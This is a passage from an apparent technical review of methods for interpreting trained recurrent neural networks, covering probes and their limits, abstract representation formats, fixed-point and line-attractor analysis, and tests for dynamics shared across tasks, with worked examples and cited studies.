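A probe can pass all of these controls and still decode information the network does not use. For example, suppose a network with two units has to report whether dots move right or left. Unit 1 is +1 for right and −1 for left, and unit 2 is +1 for red dots and −1 for green ones. The output is the value of unit 1, and unit 2 has no connection to unit 1. A probe with weights (0, 1) decodes the colour perfectly, but ablating unit 2 by setting it to zero never changes the answer. If unit 2 did connect to unit 1, colour could affect the output a few steps later, so an ablation test has to run to the end of the trial.

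Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a network with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a fast and a slow hidden state. At the last step, linear probes could detect with about 90% accuracy whether, for example, a Sudoku solution broke a rule or a maze path was valid. But removing the directions the probes had found did no more damage than removing random directions.

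The hidden states as a whole did matter, since setting the slow state to zero at every step lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. In the maze task, probes decoded information about the path from both states, but their accuracy did not predict the different effects of replacing each state. Replacing the fast state with one from another maze, from the fourth step on, lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the final readout.

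An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the information is unused, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore recommends that an intervention remove all of the target information and leave unrelated information alone. Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at an object's position changed the network's count, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well at those positions, but replacing the activity had no effect.

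### Testing for an abstract format

An ordinary probe trains on examples of every condition. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used a harder test, training the probe on some conditions and testing it on others. They call its accuracy on this test cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), and say a variable has an abstract format when CCGP is significantly higher than it would be if the conditions lay at random positions.

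The four task vectors from the earlier example form a square, whereas in the alternative arrangement below, all four points are equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron.

| Task | Square | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|
| Go | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Dly Go | (1, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 3) |
| Anti | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 3) |
| Dly Anti | (3, 3, 1) | (3, 3, 1) |

In both arrangements, a probe trained on all four tasks can detect the delay perfectly by checking whether unit 2 is above 2. If the probe trains only on Go and Dly Go, its boundary lies halfway between them. In the square, this boundary is unit 2 = 2, which also classifies Anti and Dly Anti correctly. In the tetrahedron, it is unit 2 + unit 3 = 4. Anti gives 1 + 3 = 4 and Dly Anti gives 3 + 1 = 4, so both lie on the boundary and the probe performs at chance on them. CCGP is therefore 100% for the square and 50% for the tetrahedron.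 The vector arithmetic also fails in the tetrahedron, because Anti + (Dly Go − Go) is (3, 3, 5), while Dly Anti is (3, 3, 1). The two arrangements would look the same on a plot of units 1 and 2 alone.

The tetrahedron's own advantage is that a linear readout can divide its four points into pairs in any way, including Go and Dly Anti against the other two, which is impossible in the square. Bernardi and colleagues measure this flexibility as shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of a linear classifier over all ways of dividing the conditions into equal halves. A network can have much of both advantages. If unit 3 is at 1.5 instead of 3 for Dly Go and Anti, the probe trained on Go and Dly Go classifies the other two tasks correctly, and every division into pairs is still possible as long as noise is low.

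Bernardi and colleagues found this kind of compromise in monkeys. The monkeys learned whether to hold or release a button for each of four images, and which images led to a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without a cue. After seeing the change for one image, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had worked out that the context had changed. Neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas represented this hidden context and other variables in an abstract format, but a linear readout could still separate many other groupings of the eight conditions.

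### When training produces an abstract format

Learning many tasks can be enough to produce such formats. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, gave feedforward networks inputs that depended on five underlying variables. They scrambled the inputs so thoroughly that a classifier trained on half of the variables' range did badly on the other half. The networks then learned several yes-or-no tasks, each defined by a random flat boundary in the five-dimensional space. When the networks learned eight tasks, a classifier that read the last hidden layer and was trained on one half of the range was more than 90% accurate on the other half.

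Their explanation is that the answers to P such tasks vary along only about P or 5 dimensions, whichever is smaller. Training strengthens activity with that number of dimensions, and this activity must follow the underlying variables for the network to answer correctly. The tasks must share this structure. Johnston and Fusi also created grid tasks by dividing the space into a grid and assigning each cell to a category at random. Networks that learned only grid tasks did not develop an abstract format. When a network also learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries, it still had the abstract format after more than 45 grid tasks were added.

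Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, extended this to recurrent networks. Their networks received 20 noisy, scrambled observations of a point in a plane, then reported which side of each of several lines the point lay on. A linear regression trained to recover the point from the hidden state, using only points in three quadrants of the plane, explained 96% of the variance in the fourth, compared with 97% when training covered all four. For points in more than two dimensions, the regression did poorly if the network had fewer tasks than dimensions.

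They also proved that a network with the best possible outputs must hold an estimate of the point. Let μ be the average of the t observations so far, with the scrambling undone, and let σ be the size of the noise. For a line c·x = b, where c has length 1, the best output is the probability Φ((c·μ − b)√t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the position gives

c·μ = b + (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(output)

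With σ = 0.2 and t = 4, the factor σ/√t is 0.1. If the line is x₁ = 0 and the output is 0.84, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, so μ lies 0.1 to the right of the line. If the output for the line x₂ = 0 is 0.5, μ lies on that line. The two outputs place μ at (0.1, 0), so a network that can produce both must have this information in its hidden state. The proof needs noise because without it the correct outputs are 0 or 1, which give the side of the line μ is on but not its distance from the line.

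These networks produce outputs for all their tasks on every trial. A network with a rule input performs one task at a time, and Vafidis and colleagues argue that this is why networks trained on context-dependent tasks typically do not separate the stimulus variables in this way. Their result therefore does not apply to the networks trained on the 20-task battery. However, the steps between task vectors suggest that a network with rule inputs can represent the task itself in an abstract format.

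### Tasks given as sentences

In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) tested whether such a format helps a network with tasks it has never practised. They used 50 tasks similar to those in the 20-task battery, training each recurrent network on 45 and measuring its accuracy on its first attempts at the other five. Most of the networks received a written instruction instead of a rule input. A pretrained language model with fixed weights turned the instruction into numbers, which a trained linear layer reduced to 64 inputs. Each task had 15 wordings of its instruction for training and 5 for testing.

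| How the network learns its task | Accuracy on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| A separate rule vector for each task, with no shared structure | 39% |
| GPT-2, trained to predict the next word | 57% |
| Word counts only | 64% |
| GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters | 68% |
| CLIP, trained to match captions with images | 68% |
| SBERT, tuned on the meaning of whole sentences | 79% |
| SBERT, larger version | 83% |
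| Rule vectors that combine ten hand-coded task features | 88% |

The 39% baseline differs from chance because all tasks share some requirements, such as waiting for the signal to respond. The language model's size mattered less than what it had learned, since GPT-2 XL did little better than word counts. When Riveland and Pouget held out several tasks from the same family, the larger SBERT network's performance fell to 71%, but the hand-coded network's also fell, to 72%.

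The arrangement of hidden states in the successful networks resembled the square. In one comparison, the unseen task was to choose the weaker of two stimuli in modality 1. In the larger SBERT network, a consistent direction in the activity separated "choose the weaker" from "choose the stronger", and the activity for the unseen task lay at the correct position along it. This network scored 82% on the task, while the GPT-2 XL network, which had no such direction, scored 6%.

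To measure this, the researchers trained a probe to distinguish the stronger and weaker versions of the task in modality 2 and tested it in modality 1. Across unseen tasks, CCGP correlated with accuracy at r = 0.61, so it accounted for a little over a third of the variation. Giving a network the instruction for a different task lowered both CCGP and accuracy. But swapping the instruction changes everything it conveys, so this result does not show that the "weaker" direction itself was responsible. Ablating that direction alone would be a more direct test.

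Riveland and Pouget also repeated the test of combined rule inputs on tasks the networks had not been trained on. For the networks with separate rule vectors, combining the vectors of related tasks raised accuracy from 39% to 60%. This extends the 2019 result, where the networks had already been trained on the target task.

In another experiment, the researchers decoded the task into words. They withheld the instruction and let a network use feedback on its responses to adjust its 64 instruction inputs until it performed the task. A second network, trained for this purpose, then turned the first network's hidden states into a sentence. Given these sentences, a partner network that had trained on all the tasks reached 93% performance. It reached only 31% when the researchers copied the 64 input values directly into it. The partner had the same architecture as the first network, but the values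 were useful only with the weights of the network that had produced them.

Generalisation also depends on which tasks a network was trained on. In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) built nine tasks by pairing three sensory cues with three motor cues. Their networks, which were not recurrent, were trained on every cue but not on the pairs used in the test. After training on three pairs, the networks scored about 24% on new ones. After training on six, standard networks scored 49% and networks with an attention mechanism scored between 66% and 95%. A network's failure to combine familiar parts may therefore come from its training set rather than its architecture.

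### Features that are easy to learn

Researchers can only probe for variables they have thought of, and they often get their ideas from principal components or other measures based on variance. Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can mislead them. They trained a feedforward network on 32 binary inputs to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly. *Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. On a plot of the top two principal components, the hidden states fell into two clusters that reflected only the easy feature.

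Easy features account for more of the variance than hard ones partly because the network learns them first. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Hard features also have more possible encodings. For example, a network can build an odd-or-even judgement from simpler steps in several ways, and spreading the computation over them leaves less variance for the final answer. A feature's share of the variance also depends on how common it is in the training data.

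The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues found these biases in feedforward and convolutional networks and in transformers, and they may also apply to recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks. For example, whether two remembered directions match is a nonlinear function of the stimuli, much like the odd-or-even judgement, so it could account for little of the variance in a network's activity even if the network computes it reliably.

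Ablation does not remove the problem, because researchers usually choose what to ablate with the same biased methods. They may confirm that a strong signal matters and never look for a weaker one that matters as much. A signal could even have no readable format. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so a linear probe would find nothing even though the computation is exact. Such schemes are slow, which may be one reason why networks tend towards simpler formats. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which internal signals account for each part of it. In the network with two features, ablating the strong signal would leave the odd-or-even answers intact, so a researcher who tested both outputs would know that those answers depend on another signal.

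## Finding fixed points and the dynamics around them

To study how a network gets from one hidden state to the next, which probes and ablations do not reveal, researchers treat the trained network as a dynamical system. This is a rule that gives every hidden state a direction and a speed of movement. The space of hidden states has hundreds of dimensions, too many to inspect the rule everywhere, so *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) proposed starting with the fixed points, where movement stops. Near a fixed point the dynamics are approximately linear, which makes them easy to analyse.

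### The procedure

Write the network equation as dh/dt = F(h), with the input held constant. The method then has five steps:

1. Fix the input at its value in the task period of interest and switch off the noise.
2. Run the network on ordinary trials and choose several hundred of the hidden states it visits as starting points.
3. From each starting point, let an optimisation algorithm adjust h to reduce q(h) = ½|F(h)|².
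4. Keep the end points where q is practically zero, which are fixed points, and those where q is small, which are slow points.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each of these points, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

The function q is half the squared speed of the hidden state, so it is zero only at a fixed point. Running the network until it settles would find the stable fixed points but miss the unstable ones, because the state moves away from them. Minimising q also finds saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others.

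The Jacobian J is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the effect of a small increase in unit j on the rate of change of unit i. A small displacement δ from a fixed point changes at the rate dδ/dt ≈ Jδ. For the standard network with τ = 1, J = −I + D W_rec, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of each unit's activation function at its current input.

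A displacement along an eigenvector of J grows or shrinks without changing direction, scaling as e^(λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. It decays if λ is negative, grows if λ is positive, and persists if λ is close to zero. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce a rotation whose frequency is the imaginary part. In networks defined by a step-by-step update, each step multiplies the displacement by λ, so it decays when |λ| is below 1 and persists when λ is close to 1.

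### A network with one unit

The whole procedure fits on paper for a single unit that excites itself:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x + b)

Here x is the unit's activity, b is its input, and time is in units of τ. With b = 0, the fixed points satisfy x = tanh(2x). Zero is one solution. Starting from 0.9 and repeatedly replacing x with tanh(2x) gives 0.947, then 0.956, and eventually about 0.96, which is the second solution. By symmetry, −0.96 is the third.

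The Jacobian is the single number −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(2x + b)). At a fixed point tanh(2x + b) equals x, so this simplifies to 1 − 2x². At zero it is +1, so small displacements grow. At ±0.96 it is about −0.83, so small displacements shrink. The network therefore has two stable states with an unstable one between them, and it can store one bit as the sign of x.

The example also shows how minimising q differs from running the network. From x = 0.3, running the network takes x up to 0.96, but minimising q takes it down to the unstable fixed point at 0, because the speed falls in that direction.

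Changing the input b can make a stable and an unstable fixed point merge and vanish. This happens when the Jacobian is zero, at x = ±0.707. Rearranging the fixed-point equation gives b = artanh(x) − 2x, which for x = −0.707 is −0.881 + 1.414 = 0.533. Only the upper fixed point remains when b is above about 0.53, and only the lower one remains when b is below about −0.53.

This is how the network overwrites its bit. Suppose x is at −0.96 and an input pulse sets b to 1. The lower fixed point no longer exists, so x rises and passes 0 after about 2.2 time units. When the pulse ends, x settles at +0.96 if it has passed 0 and falls back to −0.96 if it hasn't. A pulse of b = 0.4 can't flip the bit, however long it lasts, because the lower fixed point still exists.

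With b = 0.55 the lower fixed point has just disappeared, but x still slows to a speed of 0.009 near −0.72 and takes more than 20 time units to get past. Sussillo and Barak call such a local minimum of q a ghost. On a trial that lasts ten time units, a ghost would hold a memory as well as a real fixed point, which is one reason they search for both slow points and fixed points.

### Points, lines, rings and planes

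An attractor is a stable fixed point or a set of nearly stable ones. The eigenvalues show which kind it is.

| Attractor | Eigenvalues at each of its points | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Point | All negative | One item from a short list, such as a bit |
| Line | One near zero, the rest negative | A graded quantity, such as accumulated evidence |
| Ring | One near zero, along the ring | A direction |
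| Plane | Two near zero, the rest negative | Two graded quantities |

Sussillo and Barak demonstrated point attractors in a network of 1,000 units that had to remember three bits, the signs of the last pulses on three input channels. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and 16 were saddle points with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network uses these saddles, Sussillo and Barak flipped one bit with pulses of increasing size. Larger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until it crossed over to the new memory. The other two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

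Another network, with 100 units, was trained to output the average of the last two pulses it received, so it needed to hold two graded values. Its slow points formed a plane, but only two of them were true fixed points. When the network ran without input for 1,000 seconds, its state drifted across the plane towards the stable fixed point. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter.

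MemoryPro requires a network to remember a direction, which calls for a ring of fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues found such a ring, surrounding a stable fixed point, in a network trained only on this task. The context and memory periods have the same inputs and therefore the same fixed points. Before the stimulus, the state rests at the central fixed point. The stimulus pushes it outwards, and when the stimulus ends, the state settles on the part of the ring that corresponds to the stimulus direction. In the response period, the fixation input is off, so the fixed points are different. They also form a ring, but this ring is tilted towards the output directions, so the network outputs the remembered direction.

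### Integrating motion in one context and colour in the other

The best-known result of the method comes from Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), who asked in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* how the same stimulus can drive a decision in one context and have almost no effect in another. They trained two macaques, A and F, to judge either the motion or the colour of moving dots and to answer by looking at one of two targets. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated which feature to judge, and the strength of both features varied randomly from trial to trial.

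The researchers recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, which combine the activity of several neurons, in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in eye movements. Most recordings came from separate sessions, so the population responses are averages over trials. In the space of the first 12 principal components, they used regression to find four perpendicular directions, one each for choice, motion, colour and context.

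While the dots were on the screen, the population state moved gradually along the choice direction, and the evidence also pushed it sideways along the motion and colour directions. Strong irrelevant motion hardly affected the choice, but it pushed the state further sideways than relevant motion of medium strength did. This is evidence against explaining the monkeys' behaviour by early filtering, in which the brain removes the irrelevant feature before it reaches prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues also considered that the motion direction or the choice direction might rotate between contexts, so that the two overlapped only when motion mattered, but both directions stayed nearly the same. In monkey F, colour and choice produced similar patterns of activity, so the colour data were ambiguous and early filtering remained possible there.

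To find a possible mechanism, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received noisy motion and colour inputs at full strength in both contexts, along with inputs that specified the context, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. Its trajectories resembled the monkeys' in most respects. One difference was that the sideways push lasted as long as the stimulus in the network but faded earlier in the monkeys.

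They then searched for fixed points with the context input on and the sensory inputs off. In each context, the fixed points formed a line along the choice direction, with a stable fixed point at each end, one for each answer. Along the line, one eigenvalue was close to zero and the rest were strongly negative. The network's position along the line therefore stores the evidence accumulated so far, and any displacement away from the line decays quickly.

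We also need the dynamics around the line to explain how the network ignores the irrelevant feature. Mante and colleagues placed the network at a fixed point and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion. The pulse moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts, and the state then relaxed back to the line. In the motion context this relaxation carried the state further in the direction of the evidence, and in the colour context it cancelled the movement caused by the pulse.

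The two eigenvectors of the near-zero eigenvalue explain this. The right eigenvector r points along the line. The left eigenvector s, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, determines how much of a displacement remains. If s is scaled so that s·r = 1, a pulse that displaces the state by i eventually moves it s·i along the line. The two eigenvectors can point in different directions because a recurrent network's connection from one unit to another need not match the connection back.

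A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Let x be the position along the line and y a sideways displacement. A motion pulse adds (1, 1) to the state and a colour pulse adds (1, −1). The dynamics are

motion context: dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −y

colour context: dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = −y

In both contexts every point with y = 0 is a fixed point, so the x-axis is a line attractor. In the motion context, a motion pulse moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, 1). As y decays to 0, x increases by another 1, so the state settles at (2, 0). A colour pulse instead moves the state from (0, 0) to (1, −1), and x then decreases by 1 as y returns to 0, so the state ends back at (0, 0). The selection vector in this context is (1, 1), and its dot products with the motion and colour pulses are 2 and 0. In the colour context the selection vector is (1, −1), and the dot products are 0 and 2. Each pulse initially moves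 the state by 1 along the line in either context, so this initial movement is not enough to tell which feature counts.

The trained network does all this with a single set of weights. The context input moves each unit to a different point on its activation curve. This changes the slopes in D, and therefore the Jacobian and its eigenvectors.

The researchers also trained a variant without internal noise and only on strong stimuli, which don't require long integration. This network had a saddle point between two stable states instead of the original network's line attractor. It still selected its input through the left eigenvector, so the selection mechanism does not depend on a line attractor.

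The network shows that this mechanism can produce such behaviour and most of the recorded activity. It is less certain that the monkeys' brains use it. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted the recordings equally well with a model in which context changes the recurrent dynamics and one in which context subtly changes the inputs.

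### Counting evidence in reviews

Line attractors also appear in networks unrelated to neuroscience. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to read a review one word at a time and classify it as positive or negative. They used three sets of texts and four architectures, one standard and three gated, and chose the best network for each combination. Their main example is an LSTM, a gated network with separate memory cells, trained on Yelp reviews.

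With the input set to zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points. The points lay along a curve closely aligned with the output weights, so the position on the curve corresponded to the network's verdict. The eigenvalues gave the length of the network's memory in words. If a displacement shrinks by a factor λ at each word, its time constant is 1/|ln λ|. The slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words (λ ≈ 0.999), and the next two had time constants of roughly 100 (λ ≈ 0.99). After 175 words, about the length of an average Yelp review, 84% of the first word's effect would remain at λ = 0.999, compared with 17% at λ = 0.99.

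The left eigenvector again determined what the network kept. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a simple classifier to pick positive, negative and neutral words, then took the dot product of the left eigenvector with each word's immediate effect on the hidden state. The products had opposite signs for positive and negative words and were near zero for neutral ones. The right eigenvector pointed along the curve. Reading "delicious" moves the state a step towards one end and "horrible" moves it towards the other, so the network mostly counts positive and negative words. The mechanism appeared in nearly all the networks, although a standard network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

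Counting words ignores their order, so it cannot explain how a network processes "not bad". On Yelp reviews, the gated networks were 95.1% to 95.8% accurate, while a classifier that only counts words was 93.4% accurate. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that an undiscovered mechanism for negation accounts for the difference. On IMDB film reviews, however, the word-counting classifier was more accurate than all four networks.

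A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), looked for such a mechanism in an artificial task where "extremely" affected the next word and "not" affected the next four. The trained network had a line attractor, and the linearised dynamics around it also contained directions along which activity decayed quickly after each modifier. A line is the simplest case, for tasks with two categories. With N categories, the attractors form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories, according to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026).

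In the sentiment networks, linearisation is useful for explaining a single step but cannot replace the full network. Predicting the next hidden state from the linear dynamics at the nearest fixed point gave an error of about 10%. These errors accumulated over many words, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task hardly needs nonlinear dynamics.

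### Where the method fails

The procedure begins by holding the input constant. This suits the multitask networks, whose inputs change only between task periods, but not a network that controls a moving arm. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) includes such a network. It drives six simulated muscles and receives their lengths and the position of the hand as feedback, so its inputs change constantly and depend on its own outputs. This makes its dynamics very difficult to interpret directly.

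When conditions change from step to step, it can help to hold them constant at each step and find the fixed point there. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) does this for a recurrent image classifier. The classifier's fixed point moved from step to step, and the hidden state followed it almost exactly one step behind. An untrained version also had an attracting fixed point at every step, so the attraction came from the architecture and not from learning.

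Oscillations are another case that linearisation explains only in part. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies and found an unstable fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. The imaginary parts of its eigenvalues matched the required frequencies well. But a linear system with an unstable rotation spirals outwards forever, so linearisation cannot explain what limits the size of the oscillation. The nonlinear dynamics create a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby states approach.

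Limit cycles can also appear when nothing in the task repeats. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained networks to stay silent for a delay and then respond. During the delay, some networks moved along a set of slow points, while others followed part of a limit cycle. The two kinds of network differed in behaviour only after the trial, when those with a limit cycle kept repeating the response. High learning rates, long delays and a requirement of 30 milliseconds of silence after the response all made limit cycles more likely. The team also trained more than 35,000 networks on a related task to study how the learning rate and the delay affect learning. In one network, a line of slow points formed early in training and later turned into a limit cycle. The fixed points of a trained network may therefore depend on details of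 the training that a researcher would not think to report.

The search can also miss fixed points. It finds only those it reaches from its starting states, and it can't guarantee that the list is complete. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes a class of networks in which an exact method can find every fixed point. One such network had 17, and an approximate search, using a different algorithm from Sussillo and Barak's, generally found fewer with the same amount of computation.

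Whether a point counts as fixed also depends on the threshold the researcher chooses for q, and published thresholds are hard to compare because papers define q differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues required q below 10⁻⁸ and defined q as the squared speed divided by the number of units. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) required q below 10⁻¹⁰ and used the squared speed itself. Sussillo and Barak used half the squared speed. In a network of 100 units, a squared speed of 10⁻⁶ gives a q of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶ or 5 × 10⁻⁷, respectively.

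A fixed point that the search finds may be irrelevant, like the two in the three-bit network with no apparent use. The ring in MemoryPro is present during the context period but has no role until the memory period. Researchers therefore have to compare fixed points with the path the network's state takes, or perturb the state and see where it goes.

Network size limits the method in practice. The Jacobian of a network with 1,000 units has a million entries, which a laptop can handle. With 100,000 units it has ten billion, which take up about 40 gigabytes at single precision, and the time needed to compute all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of units. A large network that performs a complicated task may also have too many relevant regions to examine one by one. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

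### Learned boundaries and reduced models

Two lines of work from 2025 study what lies between the fixed points. When a network has several stable states, a boundary separates the starting states that lead to each. In the one-unit network with b = 0, the boundary is the unstable fixed point. In a network with 64 units, it is a 63-dimensional surface, and a saddle is only one point on it.

Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a second neural network to compute a function ψ(h) of the first network's state h that is zero only on the boundary between basins of attraction. They require ψ to grow exponentially along every trajectory, following dψ/dt = λψ with λ > 0. This allows ψ to remain zero on the boundary, since a state that starts there stays there. A state near the boundary starts with a small ψ and takes a long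 time to reach an attractor. For the equation dx/dt = x − x³, which has stable states at ±1, a solution with λ = 1 is ψ = x/√|1 − x²|, which is zero at the unstable point x = 0.

In a 64-unit network with a one-bit memory, the learned function closely matched the boundary that Dabholkar and Barak found by simulation. They also used the function to find the smallest push that would flip the bit, which was shorter than the push needed when aiming straight at the other stable state. In a system with only limit cycles, where a search for fixed points finds nothing, the method located the boundary between two stable oscillations. Functions that are zero throughout a region also satisfy the equation, so the training has to discourage them.

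*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the whole network with one or two equations. The method starts from a known fixed point and its slowest eigenvectors. Under fairly general conditions, there is a smooth curve or surface tangent to these eigenvectors at the fixed point, and trajectories that start on it stay on it. When it also attracts nearby states, the movement along it describes the network's behaviour after brief initial transients. An algorithm uses simulated trajectories to fit polynomials for the surface and the movement along it. Unlike a linearisation, the resulting model can contain several fixed points or a limit cycle.

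They applied this to a 100-unit network that performs the context-dependent task of Mante and colleagues, and reproduced its decisions with one equation. With the stimulus off, the supposed line attractor was a slow curve leading to a single stable fixed point. With a constant stimulus on, the curve held two stable fixed points, one for each choice, and an unstable one between them. The stimulus moved the unstable point so that the starting state lay on the side of the correct choice. The one-unit network behaves the same way. Setting b to 0.2 moves its unstable fixed point from 0 to about −0.2, so a state that starts at 0 goes to the upper stable state, now at about +0.97. On this account, the immediate push from the stimulus does not determine the choice, and for some weak stimuli it pointed toward the wrong choice.

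The apparent ring attractor in a 256-unit MemoryPro network is a closed curve with one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two slow paths, so a remembered direction drifts slowly. Marraffa and colleagues argue that a tiny change in the weights would destroy a true ring of fixed points, while their closed curve survives small changes. This fits the 2013 finding of a plane of slow points with only two true fixed points. They also suggest that all networks trained on short-term memory share this structure, but they examined only one such network, and Kurtkaya and colleagues found a different solution, limit cycles.

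Building a reduced model requires knowing the approximate position of at least one fixed point, so the method supplements the older search rather than replacing it. The reduced models also varied in accuracy. The two-equation model of a sine-wave network nearly matched the network's frequency (1.92 Hz against 1.91 Hz), but its normalised trajectory error was about 0.5, compared with about 0.03 for the model of the decision network with its stimulus on.

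## Testing whether tasks share the same dynamics

A search for fixed points requires constant input, so it covers one task period at a time. Suppose separate searches find a ring of fixed points in the memory period of each of two tasks. The network may have learned one mechanism that serves both tasks, or two that look alike. Driscoll and colleagues developed a test to distinguish these cases. The tasks might share what they call a dynamical motif, which is the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carry out one computation for a given input. Examples include a ring that holds a direction and a boundary that pushes the state towards one of two choices.

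### Following fixed points from one input to another

The test is called input interpolation, and it uses inputs that the network never received in training. For two inputs u₁ and u₂, the researchers compute the blend

u(α) = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

and raise α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, searching for fixed points at each step. If two tasks differ only in their rule input, α = 0.25 means that the first task's rule unit is at 0.75 and the second's is at 0.25.

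A network that performs 15 tasks can have hundreds of fixed points, most of them irrelevant to the period under study, so at each step the researchers also run the network from the start of the trial and pick the fixed point closest to its state at the end of the period. They record how far this point has moved since the previous step and whether it is stable. If it moves smoothly and the dynamics around it stay about the same, they count the motif as shared. If it jumps suddenly or its stability changes, which indicates a bifurcation (a qualitative change in the fixed points), they count the motifs as distinct.

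The one-unit network from the previous section, dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x + b), shows both outcomes. Suppose task A sets b to 0, task B sets it to 0.4, and the state starts near the lower fixed point. As b rises from 0 to 0.4, this fixed point moves smoothly from −0.96 to −0.87, so the tasks share it. If task B instead sets b to 1, the lower fixed point is at −0.80 when α = 0.50 and has disappeared by α = 0.55. The state then settles at 0.99, so the tasks do not share the lower fixed point.

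### One ring for two tasks

In the network trained only on MemoryPro, Driscoll and colleagues interpolated between the inputs of the memory and response periods and found a ring at every step. The two periods therefore share a single ring, which rotates towards the output directions when the fixation input drops to 0.

They then trained networks on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti together. For a given stimulus, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them at every step as the rule input changed from MemoryPro to MemoryAnti. The unstable point moved during this change, so the state went to one stable point in MemoryPro and the other in MemoryAnti.

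After the stimulus period, both tasks used the same ring, and the position on it corresponded to the response direction. A stimulus at 90 degrees in MemoryAnti led to the same part of the ring as one at 270 degrees in MemoryPro. The network reversed the direction while the stimulus was still on, then held the response direction in memory. A probe trained to read the stimulus direction from the ring in MemoryPro would therefore be off by 180 degrees in MemoryAnti.

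A small network might share a ring between tasks because it lacks the capacity for two. To test this, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks that were almost ten times as large and had no noise, and these also shared motifs. The sharing was consistent across networks, although the arrangement of their fixed points varied. The researchers suspect that it reflects what the tasks have in common, though gradient descent may contribute. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) cites several studies in which trained networks tended towards solutions with few attractors and reused motifs where possible. Sharing in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the tasks require it.

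### Groups of task periods in a 15-task network

Fifteen tasks make 105 pairs, each with several periods to compare, so the researchers needed a way to choose where to interpolate. They computed task variance separately for each task period instead of averaging it over the trial. This gave a matrix with a row for each task period and a column for each unit, which they sorted by similarity.

The rows grouped by computation more than by task. For example, response periods in which the stimulus arrives and the network must answer at once formed one group, while those in which it answers from memory formed another that relied on different units. Three tasks had a period unlike any other: ReactAnti, in which the network responds immediately in the opposite direction, and the two tasks that require it to compare exact directions.

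Interpolation confirmed that some of the grouped periods share fixed points. In ReactCategoryPro and ReactCategoryAnti (DMC and DNMC in the larger battery), the network must remember which half of the circle the first stimulus was in. Both tasks used the same two point attractors, one for each half, so the network stored the category and not the exact direction. While the stimulus was on, the tasks also shared an unstable fixed point that pushed the state away from the boundary between the halves. Two tasks that require the network to remember a direction, one task for each stimulus modality, shared a ring of fixed points.

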